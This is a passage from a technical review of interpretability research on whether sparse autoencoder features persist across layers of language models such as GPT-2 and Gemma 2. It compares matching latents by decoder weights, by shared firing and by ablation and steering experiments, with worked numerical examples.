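The same issue affects SAE Match. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in the Gemma collection used the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose think SAE Match's positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

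If two layers contain the same features, SAEs trained from a shared seed are more likely to divide them up in the same way because they start from the same weights, which could make real persistence easier to see. But a shared seed could also create false matches between latents that have barely moved from their common starting point. Such latents would keep the same index at both layers. Balagansky and colleagues found that pairing latents by index gave a much larger weight error than their optimised matching, so leftover starting weights can't explain most of the matches, though they could explain some. Counting the matched pairs that have the same index would give an upper limit on such false matches.

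### Short links and long chains

There are two ways to match latents across many layers. A direct match compares the weights at the first and last layers. A composed match chains together the matches between neighbouring layers. For example, if latent 5 at layer 10 matches latent 80 at layer 11, and latent 80 matches latent 3 at layer 12, the composed match pairs latent 5 with latent 3.

In Gemma 2 2B, matches composed by chaining layer-to-layer matches had adequate ratings over short distances, especially in later layers, but were rated lower than direct matches over longer distances. Errors accumulate along a chain. If each link were right 90% of the time and later links never corrected an error, 59% of chains would still be right after five layers and 35% after ten. One-to-one matching makes this worse because it gives every latent a match, so when a feature disappears, its chain continues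 through an unrelated latent.

Even if every link is correct, the direction can change substantially over many layers. If the drift is independent, meaning each layer turns the direction into a new dimension, the cosines multiply, so a cosine of 0.95 per layer leaves 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, after ten layers. Every link is well above a threshold of 0.7, but the cosine between the two ends is below it from the seventh layer on. If every link had a cosine of only 0.7, the ends would have a cosine of 0.08 after seven layers, about the same as the best match among 16,384 random directions.

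A chain of matched latents can look like one persistent feature even when some of its links are weak. Laptev and colleagues started from a latent for particle physics at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B and followed its nearest neighbours back to layer 0. Nearly all the descriptions from layer 7 onwards mention particle physics or something close to it, which looks like persistence over 17 layers. But the latent at layer 7 has a cosine of only 0.30 with its predecessor in the residual stream, and the one at layer 17 has a cosine of 0.48. Both are much closer to a latent in their own layer's MLP output, with cosines of 0.82 and 0.79.

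The MLPs seem to have changed the direction substantially at these two points. If the two changes were independent, the cosine between layers 6 and 24 would be only about 0.14 (0.30 × 0.48), even if every other link were perfect. In some of their steering experiments, which amplify features to change the model's output, Laptev and colleagues cut chains where the cosine with the previous stream latent falls below 0.5, a rule that would break this chain at both points. The weights therefore give little reason to think that a single direction persists across these layers, although the topic does.

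Laptev and colleagues use chains because they expect direct matching to be difficult over long distances. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that decoder matching works well only between consecutive layers, because each decoder learns to reconstruct a different distribution of vectors. They instead compare the stream vectors at the tokens on which each latent fires most strongly. The good ratings for direct matches in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B suggest that their criticism is too broad. It is stronger for features whose directions change quickly across layers, because weight matching will tend to miss these features even when their firing or meaning persists.

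### Two dictionaries for the same layer

The biggest problem for weight matching is that two SAEs trained on the same layer can learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For a larger SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

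Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no close match in any of the other eight. Overlap was higher with longer training and with the older sparsity penalty, and lower with larger dictionaries.

Those SAEs reconstruct MLP outputs, not the residual stream. Gerasimov and colleagues provide figures for the stream, using a looser test that requires only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with a different seed, and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. In a wider comparison, they counted how many latents reappear almost always or almost never:

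| Model | Layer | Reappear in at least 95% of runs | Reappear in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 33.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 44.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 48.4% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 65.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 56.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 68.1% | 0.5% |

In the Gemma results, nearly two thirds of latents at layer 7 reappear in almost every run, so random variation between SAEs is unlikely to be the main reason why almost no matched pairs there are rated the same.

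When a latent fails to reappear, the other SAEs usually still represent its content. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents lie in a lower-dimensional part of the stream that is much the same from run to run. Different SAEs seem to cover this region with different sets of directions, so a researcher who looks for an unstable latent's direction in another SAE will find nothing close to it.

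Removing unstable latents from the SAE's reconstruction harmed its accuracy and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many unstable latents respond to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. A study that follows only stable latents would therefore cover most of what the SAE contributes, but it would underrepresent features for word fragments.

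In GPT-2, stable latents are also much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match at the next layer. Unstable latents often have no match even in a second dictionary for their own layer, so they would have fewer matches at the next layer even if every feature persisted perfectly. Stable latents may represent features that persist through more layers, but this difference in match rates isn't enough to show it.

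A missing match is therefore weak evidence that a feature has disappeared. Suppose 10% of features really disappear between two layers, and 25% of the survivors, in line with the GPT-2 average, have no match because the second SAE divided them differently. Out of 1,000 features, 100 would disappear and 225 would survive without a match, so fewer than a third of the missing matches would be real disappearances. Drift beyond the threshold and unequal sparsity would lower this share further. Training several SAEs on each layer would help, because researchers could first check whether a latent has matches in the other SAEs at its own layer and then look for it in several SAEs at the next.

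A close match is stronger evidence, but it shows only that two layers use a similar direction. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity of decoder directions and similarity of activations can vary independently, even when both SAEs reconstruct the stream perfectly. Their proof concerns SAEs trained at the same point in a model, and drift between layers adds more ways for the two measures to differ. Finding out whether two layers use a similar direction on the same tokens requires running the model on text.

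## Matching features by the tokens on which they fire

Researchers can run a model on text and match latents by the tokens on which they fire, regardless of their directions. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They used existing SAEs, one for the residual stream entering each of the model's 12 layers, with 24,576 latents each. They ran 10 million tokens of the Pile through the model and compared every latent with every latent at the next layer, for a total of more than 6 billion pairs.

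### Four measures of shared firing

Suppose a latent at one layer (the upstream latent) fires on 100 tokens, a latent at the next layer (the downstream latent) fires on 50, and they share 40. Balcells and colleagues' four measures would give these values:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | Tokens on which both fire, divided by tokens on which at least one fires | 40/110 = 0.36 |
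| Sufficiency | Share of the upstream latent's tokens on which the downstream latent also fires | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| Necessity | Share of the downstream latent's tokens on which the upstream latent also fires | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely the two activation strengths rise and fall together | about 0.57 |

The last value holds if each latent always fires at the same strength and only on a tiny fraction of the text. The correlation is then roughly the number of shared tokens divided by the square root of the product of the two latents' token counts, or 40/√(100 × 50).

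For the first three measures, a latent counts as firing only if it reaches 20% of its maximum activation, so a latent with a maximum of 50 counts as silent when its activation is 8. Balcells and colleagues chose a relative cut-off because the maximum varies widely between latents. Pearson correlation uses the activation values directly, with no cut-off.

Necessity and sufficiency are most useful when a feature becomes narrower or broader. Suppose a latent for the word "evidence" fires on 100 tokens, and a latent at the next layer fires only on the 25 that come from court reports. Necessity is 1, but sufficiency is 0.25 and the correlation is about 0.5. Balcells and colleagues found a similar real case, in which a layer 2 latent responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related layer 4 latent specialises in court evidence.

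They also found latents that resemble logic gates. A layer 2 latent for Estonia has a necessity of at least 0.999 with two layer 1 latents, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This means both are almost always active when the Estonia latent fires, like the inputs of an AND gate. But this doesn't show that the model combines them, because any detector for the word "Estonia" would show the same pattern if both earlier latents happened to fire on that word.

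### How many latents have a match

Besides pass-throughs, Balcells and colleagues count latents that disappear, which have no counterpart at the next layer, and latents that appear, which have none at the previous layer. At a correlation threshold of 0.95, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers. The researchers suggest that early layers may build up features for later use, which the model drops from the stream after using them.

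These figures depend heavily on the threshold. If two latents fire equally often and at constant strength, a correlation of 0.95 requires them to fire together on 95 of every 100 tokens on which each fires. The "evidence" latent in the example would count as disappearing, even though the next layer still detects part of what it detected. With the threshold at 1, almost no latents pass through. Lowering it adds matches, but at 0.2 or below a substantial number of latents have more than ten matches each, which is too many to identify one continuing feature.

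Balcells and colleagues chose a threshold in between by binary search, starting at 0.5. At each step, an experimenter looked at random pairs of latents near the current threshold, along with GPT-3.5's descriptions of them, and judged whether the two latents in a pair meant the same thing. They raised or lowered the threshold based on these judgments until it settled near 0.95.

The descriptions are an unreliable basis for setting the threshold. One pair with a correlation of 0.998 has the descriptions "names followed by a country or position" and "the word 'aur'", though both latents detect "aur". An experimenter who trusted the descriptions would reject such a pair and set the threshold too high. Vague descriptions could lead them to set it too low, so the direction of the overall error is unclear. Some pairs below the threshold also look like plausible matches, such as "long number sequences"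 at layer 8 and "phone numbers" at layer 9, with a correlation of 0.82. Later studies have used looser rules. For example, *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), which follows latents through training instead of across layers, accepts a correlation of 0.5.

The SAEs may also affect the trend with depth. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the post that released them, reports that the variance they leave unexplained grows from about 1% at layer 0 to 9% at layer 10. The average number of active latents per token rises from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, partly because the developers kept the sparsity penalty fixed while the stream's norm grew. Less accurate dictionaries could produce fewer matches in later layers. But 14 to 20% of the latents at layers 0 to 3 never fire, and if the counts include these dead latents, features in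 early layers will look less persistent than they are. Other methods give conflicting results on whether turnover rises in later layers.

Rare latents are another source of error. Even with 10 million tokens, 86% of the pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer, and a few shared tokens can produce a high correlation by chance. Balcells and colleagues repeated the correlations with 100 million tokens and found an average change of only 0.00019. But most pairs have correlations close to zero in both samples, so the average change could be tiny even if the few high correlations, which determine what counts as passed through, changed a lot.

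We also can't infer from the turnover figures how long a typical feature lasts. If half of the latents at each layer have no match at the next, every latent might have a 50% chance of surviving each step, in which case only one in eight would last three steps. Or half of the latents might persist through the whole model while the other half change at every layer. To distinguish these cases, we need to follow individual latents across layers.

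### The "panic" latents

Balcells and colleagues give one such chain, which they found with an algorithm that groups strongly connected latents. Each correlation is between a latent in the chain and the chain's latent at the next layer.

| Layer | Correlation with next layer | Description by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | Terms related to panic and anxiety |
| 1 | 0.99 | Phrases related to feelings of intense fear or alarm |
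| 2 | 0.99 | Instances of the word "panic" |
| 3 | 0.99 | Words related to feelings of fear or distress |
| 4 | 0.98 | Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis |
| 5 | 0.96 | Words related to the concept of panic |

The correlations suggest that the feature hardly changes, although the descriptions alone suggest that it shifts from anxiety to a single word and then to urgency.

The correlations between adjacent layers also limit how much the latents at the two ends of the chain can differ. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, after subtracting each list's mean. From layer 0 to layer 5, the five angles are about 14, 8, 8, 8 and 11 degrees. Even if every change went in the same direction, the total would be about 50 degrees, so the correlation between layers 0 and 5 must be at least about 0.64. If the changes were independent, it would be about 0.92.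 The small changes therefore can't add up to a completely different latent, as they sometimes can in a long chain of cosine matches.

The layer 0 SAE reads the stream before any layer has added to it, when each vector contains only the token and position embeddings, so its latent can't respond to a context of fear or crisis. Since the later latents in the chain follow it so closely, they probably also respond mainly to the word "panic", and the changing descriptions probably reflect GPT-3.5's guesses more than any change in the model.

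Latents that respond to a single token can persist easily, because each SAE can detect the token from its embedding for as long as the embedding remains in the stream. Such latents are common in this set of SAEs. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that 76% of the latents at layer 8 can each be activated by a single token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matches latents by direction and finds that the most persistent pairs are overwhelmingly for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz" and "Matt". But responding to a token can't be enough for a close match, because far fewer than 76% of latents pass through in the later layers.

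### Looking for features that the next dictionary missed

A latent with no match might represent a feature that is still in the stream but has no latent in the next SAE. In that case the feature should show up in the next SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the stream that it fails to rebuild. Balcells and colleagues tested for this by projecting the error onto the old latent's decoder direction:

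trace = (x(l+1) − x̂(l+1)) · d(l)

Here x(l+1) is the stream at the next layer, x̂(l+1) is its reconstruction, and d(l) is the decoder direction at the earlier layer. Suppose d(l) has length 1 and the latent fires with activation 5. If the next layer's stream still contains 5 times d(l), and that layer's SAE reconstructs none of it, the trace should be about 5 and should rise and fall with the latent's activation across tokens.

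They plotted the trace against the activation across many tokens and saw no evidence that the disappearing features were still present. They concluded that these features probably no longer exist at the next layer, possibly because the features have split or merged.

The test counts against the simplest version of the worry, in which the feature continues unchanged and the next SAE leaves it out. It is much weaker evidence that the feature has gone, because the error contains only what the next SAE failed to rebuild, and these SAEs rebuild at least 91% of the variance. If two other latents are each active at 5 and each has a cosine of 0.5 with the old direction, together they supply 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 along it. The trace in the error is then zero, although the stream still contains the whole vector. Projecting the full stream, as well as the error, onto the old direction would help to reveal such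 cases.

The test would also fail to detect a feature that has rotated. If layer 7 moves the feature to a perpendicular direction and the next SAE misses it there, the feature is in that SAE's reconstruction error but leaves no trace along the old direction. The error also contains material other than missed features, which could hide a weak trace. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the error into features absent from the dictionary, linear error and nonlinear error, and finds that the nonlinear part probably contains relatively few unlearned features.

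For this test, Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as having disappeared only if its necessity was below 0.4 with every latent at the next layer. This definition is much stricter than failing to reach a correlation of 0.95, so the result is weak evidence about the many latents with a moderately good match. The definition also mostly excludes clean splits. If a latent for "evidence" splits into one for courts and one for science, the old latent is active whenever either new one fires, so its necessity is 1. Merging fits the definition better, because if four equally common features merge into one latent, each has a necessity of only 0.25 with it. Of the two explanations that Balcells and colleagues offer, merging is therefore more likely for the latents they tested.

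### What shared firing can and cannot establish

Matching features by the tokens on which they fire can track a feature whose direction changes, which matching by weights can't, and can also expose false matches between weights. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) compared the dictionary of an SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M at different points in training. Even the random starting directions matched the final ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.895, and consecutive checkpoints scored at least 0.984. Latents with such similar directions can still have unrelated firing patterns, so the study matches them by their activations instead. It compares checkpoints rather than layers, but it strengthens the worry that a shared seed can create false matches between layers.

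Balcells and colleagues compared decoder directions in early experiments but dropped the approach after unpromising results. Their passed-through latents therefore fire on similar tokens across layers, but the study doesn't show how many also keep a similar direction. Adding the decoder cosine for each matched pair would separate features that the stream may simply have carried forward from those whose direction changed.

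We can't tell from shared firing whether the earlier feature produces the later one, because a feature that the later layer computed anew would fire on the same tokens. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it more plausible that the later feature fires because of the earlier one. In their ablation check, correlation was only a weak guide to causal effect.

### Tracking by correlation in larger models

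The simplest version of the method does not use SAEs. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) correlated each coordinate of the stream in Llama 3.1 8B with the same coordinate after the next sublayer, using the last token of 1,000 texts. Most correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and they rose with depth. However, the residual sum produces high correlations whether or not features persist. If a sublayer adds an uncorrelated update with half the coordinate's standard deviation, the correlation is still 1/√1.25, or 0.89. The result mainly shows that updates are small relative to the stream. A coordinate also usually mixes many features, so its correlation does not track any single feature.

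Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tracked SAE latents through Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model short prompts with a few worked examples, such as the capitals of Peru and South Korea, followed by a question about China. At each layer they kept the five strongest latents on each token, then linked latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then removed latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text and collected the connected groups.

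Some groups, including those for China and the word "love", span nearly all of the model's layers. Others, such as those for Nigeria and "red", are concentrated in the early and middle layers. The top group for China was the same whether the prompt was about the country's capital or its currency, so the links aren't specific to one question.

A correlation over a single prompt is much weaker evidence than one over 10 million tokens. Suppose one latent detects China, another detects Asian countries but misses South Korea, and a third detects country names that begin with C. If each fires equally strongly on "China" and nowhere else in the prompt, all their correlations are 1. Over a large body of text, their correlations would be lower. A group can also branch, so a group that spans 25 layers may not contain any single feature that lasts for all 25. Deng and colleagues changed the model's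 answers in predictable ways by manipulating whole groups, which is good evidence that the groups affect the output, but not that their members are the same feature.

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) combined shared firing with interventions. They looked for sets of three latents: one in the residual stream before a layer, one in that layer's MLP output, and a target in the stream after it. A set scored highly if the target was more active when the other two fired together than their separate associations with it would predict. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the target's activation changed by at least twice its standard deviation.

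Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, 38,125 of 262,735 sets passed the test. In 88% of these, the target had a decoder cosine similarity below 0.7 with both the earlier stream latent and the MLP latent, so matching by weights at that threshold would have missed them. In Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked sets, the figure was 54%.

These results show that matching features by their weights misses many links between layers, but most of the links probably don't reflect persistent features. The method ranks candidates partly by how much the MLP changes the target, which favours newly written features over ones that the stream carries forward unchanged. In Pythia, the cosine between the earlier latent and the target is usually close to zero. This could mean either that a feature has rotated or that the MLP has used one feature to compute another. Several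 sets can also share the same MLP latent and target, so 88% is the share of sets, not of separate links.

Removing the MLP latent doesn't test whether the earlier stream latent matters, so Droste and colleagues removed the stream latent instead in the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of stream and MLP latents. In 92% of the pairs, the MLP latent's activation fell by at least two standard deviations. For these selected pairs, at least, the shared firing reflects a causal dependence of the MLP's output on the earlier latent.

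## Interventions on features that seem to persist

To help distinguish relayed features from re-derived ones, researchers have changed a model's activations and observed how later layers change. They have skipped a layer, removed an earlier latent or part of an MLP's output, and added a late latent's vector at earlier layers.

### Skipping a layer

If a layer leaves most features as they were, matched latents should be able to stand in for it. Balagansky and colleagues tried this in Gemma 2 2B with the one-to-one pairing from SAE Match. They encoded the stream at layer t, passed each latent's activation to its partner at layer t+1, and decoded the result with the layer t+1 decoder:

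x̂(t+1) = D(t+1) π(z(t)) + c(t+1)

Here z(t) lists the activations at layer t, and π reorders them to follow the pairing. The model then skipped the layer and continued from this vector. On samples of web text, Wikipedia articles and code, the researchers measured how much the prediction loss rose and how much of the true stream vector's variance the substitute explained.

From layer 10 onwards, skipping a layer this way raised the loss only slightly, and the substitutes were close to the true vectors. Before layer 10, the substitutes were less accurate and the loss rose more. The loss rose least on web text. On code, the results worsened again at the last layer.

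A simpler substitute did as well as matching, which weakens these results as evidence that features persist after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues also reconstructed the layer t vector with its own SAE and used the result as the layer t+1 vector, without matching features. In the early layers, this explained more of the variance than matching did. In later layers, the two did about equally well. In a separate comparison between layers 20 and 21, using SAEs of five different sparsities, matching gave a higher loss than the unmatched reconstruction.

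The small losses after layer 10 mainly show that a single layer changes the stream very little. Matching features across layers would add to this only if switching to the next layer's directions improved the prediction.

If matching features between layers doesn't reduce the error, that isn't strong evidence against persistence, because a few wrong pairs can cancel the benefit of many right ones. Suppose each feature has a vector of length 1, and its cosine with the same feature's vector at the next layer is 0.95. Keeping the old vector gives a squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1. Replacing it with the correct vector from the next layer removes this error, but replacing it with a wrong, perpendicular one raises the error to 2. If the errors add up, matching does no better than keeping the old vectors once 5% of the pairs are wrong.

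Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They switched only the latents whose weights matched closely and kept the old decoder directions for the rest. The closer the match they required, the more variance the substitute generally explained.

Testing whether a particular later latent depends on its earlier match requires removing the earlier latent and letting the layer run, rather than skipping the layer.

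### Removing the earlier latent

To remove latent j, researchers subtract what it adds to the reconstruction:

x′ = x − z_j d_j

If the stream simply relayed the feature, its match at the next layer should then weaken or switch off.

Laptev and colleagues ran this test in Gemma 2 2B. Their comparison of decoder directions, described earlier, gives a latent four possible origins.

| Origin | Similar latent in the previous stream | Similar latent in the MLP or attention output |
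|---|---|---|
| Translated: the stream carried it forward | Yes | No |
| Processed: a sublayer acted on an existing feature | Yes | Yes |
| Newborn: a sublayer created it | No | Yes |
| Unexplained | No | No |

For the experiment, they instead grouped latents by which of their closest matches were active on the same token. A latent could have an active match in the previous stream, the MLP output, the attention output or any combination of these. They labelled latents with no active match "from nowhere", and this was the largest group overall.

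The same latent can belong to different groups on different tokens. Latents that had only an attention match on one token had a 45% chance of appearing in the group with both attention and stream matches. A feature may therefore be newly written in one context and partly carried forward in another, so giving each latent a single origin label is too simple.

Laptev and colleagues took five tokens from each of 35 web texts and sampled up to 25 active latents per token at each of layers 6, 12 and 18, for a total of 13,106 activations. Where a latent had an active match, they removed the match at that token, checked whether the latent switched off, and measured the proportional fall in its activation.

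Removing the closest match switched off the later latent much more often than removing a random choice from the five closest. This is a demanding control, since all five are near neighbours and the random choice is the closest match one time in five. The comparison shows that cosine similarity identifies causally relevant latents, but it didn't test how often removing an unrelated latent of equal strength would have the same effect.

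The results also varied between groups:

- **One active match:** removing it weakened the later latent more than removing one of several active matches did. Matches in the previous stream had the most influence.
- **Several active matches:** switching off the later latent usually required removing all of them.
- **Matches in both the stream and a sublayer:** removing the stream match switched off the sublayer match about as often as it switched off the later latent entirely.

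When the only active match is in the previous stream, a successful removal is good evidence that the stream carried the feature across that layer. When removing the stream match also switches off an MLP match, the MLP was probably responding to the earlier feature, which would be the active relay described above.

Many later latents stayed active even after all their matches had been removed. Laptev and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents also depend on things their matching misses. Attention can also bring in information from other tokens, which the experiment left unchanged.

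The success rate has other limits. It excludes the "from nowhere" group, so it applies only to latents that already had an active match. It also depends on how far a latent is above its threshold. If a latent has a threshold of 4 and its input falls from 5 to 3.5, it switches off, which counts as a complete success. If its input instead falls from 20 to 18.5, the same amount, the latent stays on and its activation drops by only 7.5%.

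The size of the fall could be more informative than the success rate. Suppose the removed vector has length 5, and each unit of it adds 0.8 to the later latent's input through the encoder. If the layer does nothing in response to the removal, that input should fall by 4. A smaller fall would suggest that the layer restored part of the feature, and a larger fall would suggest that the layer had been amplifying it.

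Balcells and colleagues made a similar check in GPT-2 small, but matched latents by when they fire. For each similarity measure, they divided pairs of latents into ten bands and sampled ten pairs per band at each of the 11 steps between layers. They then removed the earlier latent of each pair and recorded the average change in the later one.

On all four similarity measures, more similar pairs had larger effects on average, though Jaccard similarity was the weakest predictor. The relationship between correlation and causal effect was weak, perhaps partly because effects were measured as raw changes in activation, even though some latents fire much more strongly than others. Switching off a latent with activation 5 therefore counts as a smaller effect than reducing another from 60 to 54. The sample also covers the whole range of similarity, so only the top band provides much evidence about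 pass-throughs.

### When the feature survives its own removal

A later latent can depend on an earlier one and still activate when the earlier one is removed. Balcells and colleagues point out that two earlier latents may each be enough to activate it, so removing either one alone has no effect and neither appears to be a cause.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* suggests that this kind of redundancy can be common. The study removed latents that detect a single token, then used the logit lens at the same layer to measure that token's rank in the remaining stream. It counted the token as recovered if its average rank stayed within about twice its original value. This happened for 96 to 98% of latents in two 8-billion-parameter models with Llama Scope SAEs, and for 62 to 71% in the Gemma 2 models.

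The choice of SAE affects this result even within one model. In Gemma 3 1B, the recovery rate was 91% with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs and 68% with SAEs that use BatchTopK.

No later layer had run when the study measured recovery, so the model couldn't have recomputed the token's identity. The information must still have been in the stream, either in other latents or in the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. This makes a later latent staying on after a removal weaker evidence that the next layer derived the feature independently, because the removal may have taken out only a small part of the feature. For example, if a feature has length 10 in the stream, subtracting a latent that accounts for 3 leaves 7 for the next layer to read.

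Laptev and colleagues also tried the harder task of removing a whole topic. They chose ten latents related to advanced physics and traced their matches across the model's layers. They suppressed these latents while the model continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations for topic and coherence. Suppressing matched latents across many layers worked better than suppressing only the original ten.

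They suggest that later layers can partly repair the damage from an early removal. This is plausible, especially since the prompt contained the words "theoretical physics", from which later layers could derive the topic again. But suppressing latents at more layers is also a larger intervention, which could explain some of the improvement.

### Effects that reach distant layers

Removing a feature early can also have effects many layers later, even if no single feature lasts that long. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells instead of text. Removing one latent at layer 0 significantly changed about 200 to 215 latents at each of the next five layers, and still changed 58 at layer 17. The paper concludes that the model carries early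 information forward and transforms it, rather than deriving it again at each layer.

The experiment shows that late layers depend on early ones. But if the stream had carried one feature forward unchanged, we would expect one or a few later latents to represent it. An effect on 200 latents suggests that many later computations use the feature, and the late latents may represent quite different things.

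Following one feature over several layers requires removing it, then checking a specific successor at each step. Some methods make successors easier to find. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained the latents at each layer to predict which latents would be active at the next. In GPT-2 Large, they followed a latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", from layer 14 to layer 17. Other chains of latents split or merged, and one for local syntax gradually lost its successor.

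They measured how strongly each latent's predicted vector would activate every latent at the next layer. The five next-layer latents with the strongest predicted activation accounted for 54.5% of the total with their method and 23.1% with ordinary SAEs. However, the training objective rewards this predictability, so the difference doesn't show that the model's own features persist more than ordinary SAEs suggest.

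Kaneko and colleagues' removal experiments provide a more independent check on whether the latents matter. On average, removing the most active latents found by their method changed the model's output distribution more than doing the same with any other method they compared. But the experiments didn't measure the effect on a latent's successor in a later layer, and Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't traced the causal path of a single feature through every layer.

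### Removing what the MLP adds

Droste and colleagues removed one latent's contribution to the MLP output and left the earlier latent in place. Each of their sets contained a stream latent, an MLP latent and a target. Across these sets, a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7 missed 88.0% of the 38,125 strong effects in Pythia-160M and 53.6% of those in the partial check of Gemma 3 4B.

This doesn't mean that 88% of features fail to persist, because the selection method excludes features that the MLP leaves alone. For each token, Droste and colleagues kept the candidate sets with the largest values of

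|z_s × z_u × Δz_t|

where z_s and z_u are the activations of the stream latent and the MLP latent. Δz_t is the difference between the target's activation with and without the MLP's output. If the stream carries a feature past the MLP unchanged, Δz_t is zero and so is the product. A model could carry most of its features forward perfectly and still produce the 88% figure, as long as its MLPs mostly changed other features.

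Even with the cosine threshold lowered to 0.4, matching by direction would miss 62.1% of the strong effects in Pythia and 18.9% in Gemma.

When the cosine is high, a strong effect is still more likely. In Pythia, 3,211 sets had a cosine of at least 0.7 between the MLP latent and the target, and 70.2% of these had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all sets. In Gemma, ranking sets by this cosine recovered 68.2% of the strong effects the researchers had found, while ranking by the cosine between the earlier stream latent and the target recovered only 13.8%. Many of the strong Gemma effects therefore seem to come from an MLP writing directly along the target's direction.

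The Pythia figures also imply that a feature's direction can persist while the MLP changes how strongly it activates. Of the strong effects, 4,575 had at least one cosine of 0.7 or more, and the MLP latent accounts for 2,254 of these. In the remaining 2,321, the earlier stream latent must have had a similar direction to the target. These sets resemble the "processed" pattern of Laptev and colleagues, in which a sublayer acts on a feature already present.

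The definition of a strong effect is also broad. It requires a change of two standard deviations in either direction, so it includes cases where the MLP had been suppressing the target. If the standard deviation is calculated over all tokens, a small relative change is enough for latents that rarely fire. For example, a latent that fires with activation 10 on one token in 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a fall from 10 to 9.3 would count as strong.

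Estimating how many features persist would require sampling features regardless of whether the MLP changes them, and removing the earlier stream latent instead. Droste and colleagues did remove stream latents, but they measured only how MLP latents responded.

### Adding a late vector at earlier layers

Researchers can also add a feature's vector where the model may not normally have it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, did this in Gemma 2 9B. They studied questions where the prompt contains a text that contradicts what the model learned in training, and looked for latents that make the model answer from the text. One of the most effective was at layer 28. To steer with a latent, they add its decoder vector to the stream at the last token of the prompt:

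x′ = x + αd

Layers near layer 28 had latents with decoder directions similar to the layer 28 vector, and these also steered the model. The similarity and the steering effect tended to weaken with distance from layer 28. But when Zhang and colleagues added the layer 28 vector itself at earlier layers, it steered the model about as well as at layer 28.

This is some evidence that the stream can carry the vector across several layers without the model erasing it. If layer 28 and later layers respond to the vector, adding it earlier should have much the same effect, as long as the layers in between don't erase it. Dilution needn't weaken it much, either. If the stream grew at the 4.5% per layer measured in GPT-2 XL, an unchanged vector's length relative to the stream would still be 70% of its original value after eight layers.

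But this doesn't show that the model normally uses the vector at those earlier layers. Any added vector becomes part of the residual sum, whether or not the model would have written it there. The early layers may not use it, and the effect may come entirely from later layers that read it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that adding a feature's direction can produce a behaviour while bypassing the computation that would normally create the feature.

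The strength of the intervention adds to this problem. When steering with one latent in Gemma, Zhang and colleagues set α to twice the latent's largest recorded activation. A vector that large may survive interference that would obscure the feature at its usual strength, and it may affect components that don't normally respond to the feature.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the pattern mainly forms and acts between layers 26 and 29, even though adding it earlier also works. They also found that some latents further from layer 28 seem to act differently. Steering with one at layer 24 often reduced attention to the correct answer at the next layer, but increased it at a later layer that matters more for the behaviour. They think such latents activate the later feature through further computation. If so, a latent at layer 24 and one at layer 28 can steer the model towards the same answer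 without representing the same feature.

To test whether the model uses the layer 28 vector at layer 24, researchers would first need to measure how much of it is in the layer 24 stream without steering. If it is there when the model answers from the text, they could remove it and see whether the layer 28 latent weakens and the answer changes. If it isn't there, the feature hasn't yet formed in that direction at layer 24, even if adding the vector there steers the model well.

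## How persistence varies with depth, kind of feature and criterion

Estimates of how many features persist differ widely, even for the same model, depending on which layers and features researchers examine and what they accept as a match. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues applied the same test to published SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They counted a latent as persisting if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with that of some latent at the next layer.

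### The break after the first layer

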